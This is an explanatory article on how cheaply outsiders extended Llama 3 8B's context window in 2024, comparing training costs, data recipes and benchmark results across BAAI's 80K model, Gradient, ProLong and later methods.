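Anyone with the BAAI team's data could repeat the training for roughly $130 to $260 at 2024 prices. The run took eight hours on eight A800 GPUs, or 64 GPU-hours, and an A100, which is nearly the same chip, rented for very roughly $2 to $4 an hour that year.

The extension was this cheap because Meta had already done nearly all the training. According to Meta's Llama 3 model card, pretraining the 8-billion-parameter model took 1.3 million GPU-hours, about 20,000 times as many as the extension, and on faster GPUs (H100s). At the same hourly rates, that would cost $2.6 million to $5.2 million. Meta noted in the card that because it releases the weights, "the pretraining costs do not need to be incurred by others".

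### The bill for GPT-4

The training examples may well have cost more than the training, though Zhang and colleagues gave no figure. TechRepublic's *OpenAI DevDay* reported that GPT-4 Turbo, which could take in 128,000 tokens, cost $10 per million tokens of input and $30 per million of output at its launch in November 2023. If the team sent it every text once in full, the input came to at most 3,500 × 80,000 = 280 million tokens, or $2,800. At 1,000 tokens per example, the output would have added about $105.

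For questions about a single detail, the team sent only short segments, which cost about four cents each, compared with 80 cents for a full text. If all 3,500 examples had needed only one such segment, the input would have cost less than $150. The actual cost was presumably between that and the cost of sending a full text for every example, unless the team sent the same book again for every character's biography or threw away many drafts. These estimates exclude trial runs, testing and the researchers' time.

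### The cost of using a long context

Training is a one-off expense, but a long context also takes up memory whenever someone uses it. While a model writes its answer, the GPU stores the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. In each of its 32 layers, Llama-3-8B has 1,024 numbers for a token's key and 1,024 for its value. At two bytes per number, the memory per token is

2 × 1,024 × 32 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB.

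An 8K-token text therefore takes up 1 GiB of memory, and an 80K-token text takes up 10 GiB. The model's 16-bit weights take up another 15 GiB, so the total for 80K tokens is slightly more than a 24 GB consumer graphics card can hold, though it would fit with 4-bit weights. A company that serves many users needs another 10 GiB for each additional 80K-token conversation it handles at the same time.

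These figures would be four times as high if Llama 3 did not share each set of keys and values among four query heads. Even so, memory becomes a serious obstacle at greater lengths. In *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) extended an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 4 million tokens but stopped testing at 3 million. At that length the keys and values filled about 400 GB, and the model took half an hour to process the text before it began to answer. Running one full benchmark on their 1-million-token version took four days on eight A100s, whereas the training had taken about two days on eight H100s.

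### From April to July 2024

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024. Gradient uploaded its 262K version a week later, according to the file history of Gradient's *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-262k*. A copy of the model card in Hugging Face's *Llama-3 8B Instruct 262k-GGUF* describes the training. Gradient used 32 Nvidia L40S GPUs to train first on texts of 65K tokens and then on texts of 262K. Together, the two stages took 54 updates and 164 million tokens, fewer than the BAAI team used. The text came from SlimPajama, a cleaned-up version of RedPajama, and the card lists no examples from a stronger model.

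Gradient also raised the RoPE base, ending at 207.1 million. The BAAI team chose a similar value, 200 million, without explaining why. Since they tested their model against Gradient's, they may have started from its value.

Gradient published a version of Llama 3 8B for 1 million tokens on 29 April, according to the listing in Featherless' *Llama 3 8B Instruct Gradient 1048k* (2024). The BAAI report appeared on 30 April, twelve days after Llama 3. The BAAI team could have prepared much of its data before Llama 3 came out, because neither the books nor GPT-4's questions depended on which model the team would train.

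The developer Wing Lian also extended Llama 3 8B to a 64K context, using only texts of 6K to 8K tokens. Lian trained LoRA adapters on 300 million tokens of RedPajama, according to winglian's undated model card, *Llama 3 8B 64K*. The method, PoSE, leaves gaps in the numbering of a short text's tokens, which trains the model on distances of up to 64K without processing 64K tokens.

Meta released its own long-context version, Llama 3.1, in July with a context length of 128K. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the paper about it, is dated 23 July. By then, outsiders had been offering versions of Llama 3 with longer context for about three months.

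### What the cheap step depended on

Raising the RoPE base and attaching adapters both require access to the weights, so none of this would have been possible with a model available only through an API. Meta's licence also allowed people to modify Llama 3 and distribute the result. It barred them from using the model or its output to improve other language models, but made an exception for models derived from Llama 3.

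The BAAI team also relied on GPT-4, a stronger, closed model. OpenAI's terms at the time barred customers from using its output to develop competing models. Whether a free 8-billion-parameter model with a longer context competes with GPT-4 is debatable, and Zhang and colleagues did not discuss it. If they sent GPT-4 whole books for the multi-detail questions and biographies, they needed a model that could already handle 80K tokens.

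Gradient's model suggests that outsiders could at least have made a model accept longer texts without GPT-4, though it scored lower than BAAI's on question answering. Meta did not need an outside teacher for Llama 3.1. It had an earlier Llama 3 write questions about random 8K-token chunks of long documents, then trained on those questions with the full documents, much as the BAAI team did for single-detail questions. For summaries, a Llama 3 model with an 8K-token context summarized each chunk and then summarized the summaries.

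The remaining data and tools, RedPajama, LongAlpaca, QLoRA and Unsloth, were free and public, and they saved the team labour and hardware. Wang and colleagues found that an 80 GB H100 could hold a training text of at most 64K tokens during full fine-tuning of a model this size. With 4-bit weights and Unsloth, the BAAI team fitted 80K tokens on an 80 GB GPU.

### What a larger budget bought

In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) at Princeton trained the same starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 40 billion tokens, about 140 times as many as the BAAI team used. The resulting model, ProLong, has a context length of 512K. Training on the first 20 billion tokens, in texts of up to 64K, took 2,200 H100-hours. The next 20 billion, in texts of up to 512K, took 12,200, more than five times as long for the same number of tokens. The total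 was 225 times the BAAI team's GPU-hours. Zhang and colleagues were right that more computing power could take the context well past 80K, but the training would have taken them longer than one night.

Meta used about 800 billion tokens for the long-context stage of its largest Llama 3.1 model and followed a similar method for the smaller ones. It lengthened the context in six steps. Before each step, it checked that the model's scores on short texts had recovered and that the model could find every sentence hidden in a text of the current length.

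ProLong averaged 49.4 on the HELMET benchmark at 128K tokens, compared with 46.5 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 49.7 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Gao and colleagues did not compare it with the BAAI model, but they did apply Fu's recipe to Llama-3-8B to see which abilities a model lacks when trained on a smaller budget. The resulting model found the hidden sentence every time but scored only 23.1 at ranking passages by their relevance to a question, compared with 37.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and 49.2 for the 70B model.

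Even ProLong did poorly when it had to reason about a whole book. NoCha, a test on recently published novels, gives a model pairs of contradictory claims and requires it to judge both correctly, so guessing scores 25%. On books under 75K tokens, ProLong got 28.4%, Llama-3.1-8B 17.3% and GPT-4o 55.6%. ProLong, an 8-billion-parameter model, was barely above chance after about 14,000 GPU-hours of long-context training, so a model's size and general ability probably matter more here than the length of its training texts.

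A large budget didn't guarantee good short-text performance either. *From 128K to 4M* (Xu, Ping and colleagues, 2025) compared several extended models on knowledge, mathematics and coding. ProLong averaged 40.81 and Gradient's 1-million-token model 37.36, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 61.45. ProLong solved only about 10% of the HumanEval coding problems, while Meta reported 62.2% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Gao and colleagues finished ProLong's training by fine-tuning it on UltraChat, a set of general conversations, which may explain part of the loss.

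### Two opposite findings on synthetic data

Gao and colleagues also tested whether long synthetic examples help in the final stage of training, when a model learns to follow instructions. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write questions about random chunks of long documents, and added book summaries and examples with shuffled passages. With short conversations alone, ProLong averaged 55.7 on long-context tasks. When synthetic data made up 1% to 10% of the tokens, the average fell to around 54, and at 50% it fell to 43.3. Synthetic examples still didn't help when the stronger Llama-3-70B wrote them.

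Meta found the opposite. Llama 3.1 lost much of its long-context ability when Meta fine-tuned it only on short instructions, and adding 0.1% of synthetic long data gave the best balance. Meta's long examples averaged about 38,000 tokens, against 846 for the whole mixture, so that 0.1% of examples made up about 5% of the tokens, well within the range where Gao and colleagues saw a small loss.

Gao and colleagues suggested two explanations. Meta used far more short instruction data, which may weaken long-context ability unless some long examples counteract it. In other projects, the model may have had too little long-context training beforehand, so the synthetic examples supplied it. The second explanation fits the BAAI model well, because it had no other long-context training stage. GPT-4's examples could therefore have helped it even though similar ones did not help ProLong.

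### Cheaper recipes after Llama 3.1

After Meta released a model with a 128K context, others used it as their starting point. Wang and colleagues, at Microsoft, aimed to extend a model's context using only its existing ability to handle short texts. In their method, a language model writes a task that requires several sources, and a search program finds suitable documents. The model then summarizes these in chunks of up to 4K tokens and writes an answer from the summaries. For training, they pair that answer with the full documents, so no step requires a long-context teacher model.

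Despite the paper's title, its main model was trained on data that GPT-4o wrote. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was its own teacher only in an ablation. The table gives scores on RULER, a set of 13 artificial tasks that mostly involve finding items in a long text.

| Training data | 32K tokens | 128K tokens | 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4o's examples | 89.5 | 82.0 | 69.6 |
| With Llama 3.1's own examples | 83.7 | 80.0 | 66.1 |
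| Without synthetic examples | 84.9 | 78.2 | 63.5 |
| Short instructions only | 83.0 | 61.0 | 46.6 |
| Larger RoPE base, no training | 71.0 | 58.8 | 48.1 |

The BAAI report lacks this kind of comparison. GPT-4o's examples added about 6 points at 1 million tokens, and Llama's own examples added less than half as much. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from the rest of the mixture, which included long books, papers and code. Much of the gain from synthetic data in this case came from using a stronger teacher.

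Xu and colleagues, at NVIDIA and the University of Illinois, extended the context of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without long synthetic examples. They trained it on 1 billion tokens of ordinary text joined into very long sequences, then fine-tuned it on 100,000 instructions of under 8K tokens each. They still used GPT-4o to improve the answers in the instruction data. The resulting UltraLong models have context lengths of 1, 2 and 4 million tokens, and took about 5, 6 and 13 hours to train on 256 H100s. The 1-million-token model averaged 62.47 on the short-text tests, slightly above the original model, which shows that extending context need not damage short-text ability. The evidence for 4 million tokens is limited, since the only test at that length was finding a number hidden in meaningless text.

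In *LiteLong*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2025) reduced the computing time needed to prepare training data. They had two open models propose topics for each category of a book-classification system and a third remove the weak ones. A keyword search then gathered documents on each topic to form texts of 128K tokens. This took 6 GPU-hours, compared with 806 for an earlier method that generated queries for every document, and the resulting model scored higher (61.90 against 55.25). Jia and colleagues still trained Llama-3-8B on about 4 billion tokens, so the reduction applies only to data preparation.

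| Model | Context before and after | Long-context training tokens | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient 262K | 8K to 262K | 164 million | not stated |
| 80K model | 8K to 80K | about 280 million | 64 (A800) |
| ProLong | 8K to 512K | 40 billion | 14,400 (H100) |
| Wang and colleagues' 1M model | 128K to 1M | 1.2 billion | about 380 (H100) |
| UltraLong 1M | 128K to 1M | 1 billion | about 1,300 (H100) |

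### A new ability or one the model already had?

The case can be read as a warning that an open model's limits at release may not last. Meta released Llama 3 with an 8K context, and outsiders removed that limit within a week. Anyone assessing what an open model could do, for good or ill, should expect similar changes whenever a few hundred GPU-hours are enough to make them. The modified model may also behave differently from the one its developer tested. Zhang and colleagues reported no tests of whether theirs still refused harmful requests, and Xu and colleagues wrote that their work did not address safety alignment.

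A more modest reading is that the training mostly brought out an ability the model already had. Zhang and colleagues wrote of an "inherent (yet largely underestimated) potential" for longer contexts, which fits Fu's argument that pretraining supplies most of the ability. The last row of Wang and colleagues' table partly supports this reading. With a larger base and no further training, Llama 3.1 scored 48.1 at 1 million tokens, over two-thirds of the trained model's score. However, Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 on long texts, so the result is weaker evidence about the original Llama 3. Enlarging the base also made the model worse at lengths it already supported, with its score at 32K tokens falling from 89.8 to 71.0.

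Both readings can be true, because a model can accept a long text without using it well. Gradient's 1-million-token model found every hidden number in Xu and colleagues' test. But when Wang and colleagues hid a sentence in ordinary essays, the model often missed it if it was in the middle. On LV-Eval, which asks questions about texts of up to 256K tokens, it scored about half as high as Llama 3.1, even at lengths below 128K.

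Well-funded developers had similar trouble. By late 2024, Qwen2, Phi-3-small and Mistral-Nemo all had a stated context length of 128K. When Gao and colleagues tested how well the models recalled items from a list at that length, they scored 38.2, 22.3 and 14.6 out of 100, while ProLong scored 98.8.

The best cheaply extended models can recall such items almost perfectly, but tasks that involve the whole text remain much harder. Wang and colleagues' 1-million-token model found a single hidden item every time at its full length. On picking out the most common words in a text, its score fell from 99.1 at 4K tokens to 15.4 at 64K and 1.9 at 128K, a length Llama 3.1 already supported before they extended it.
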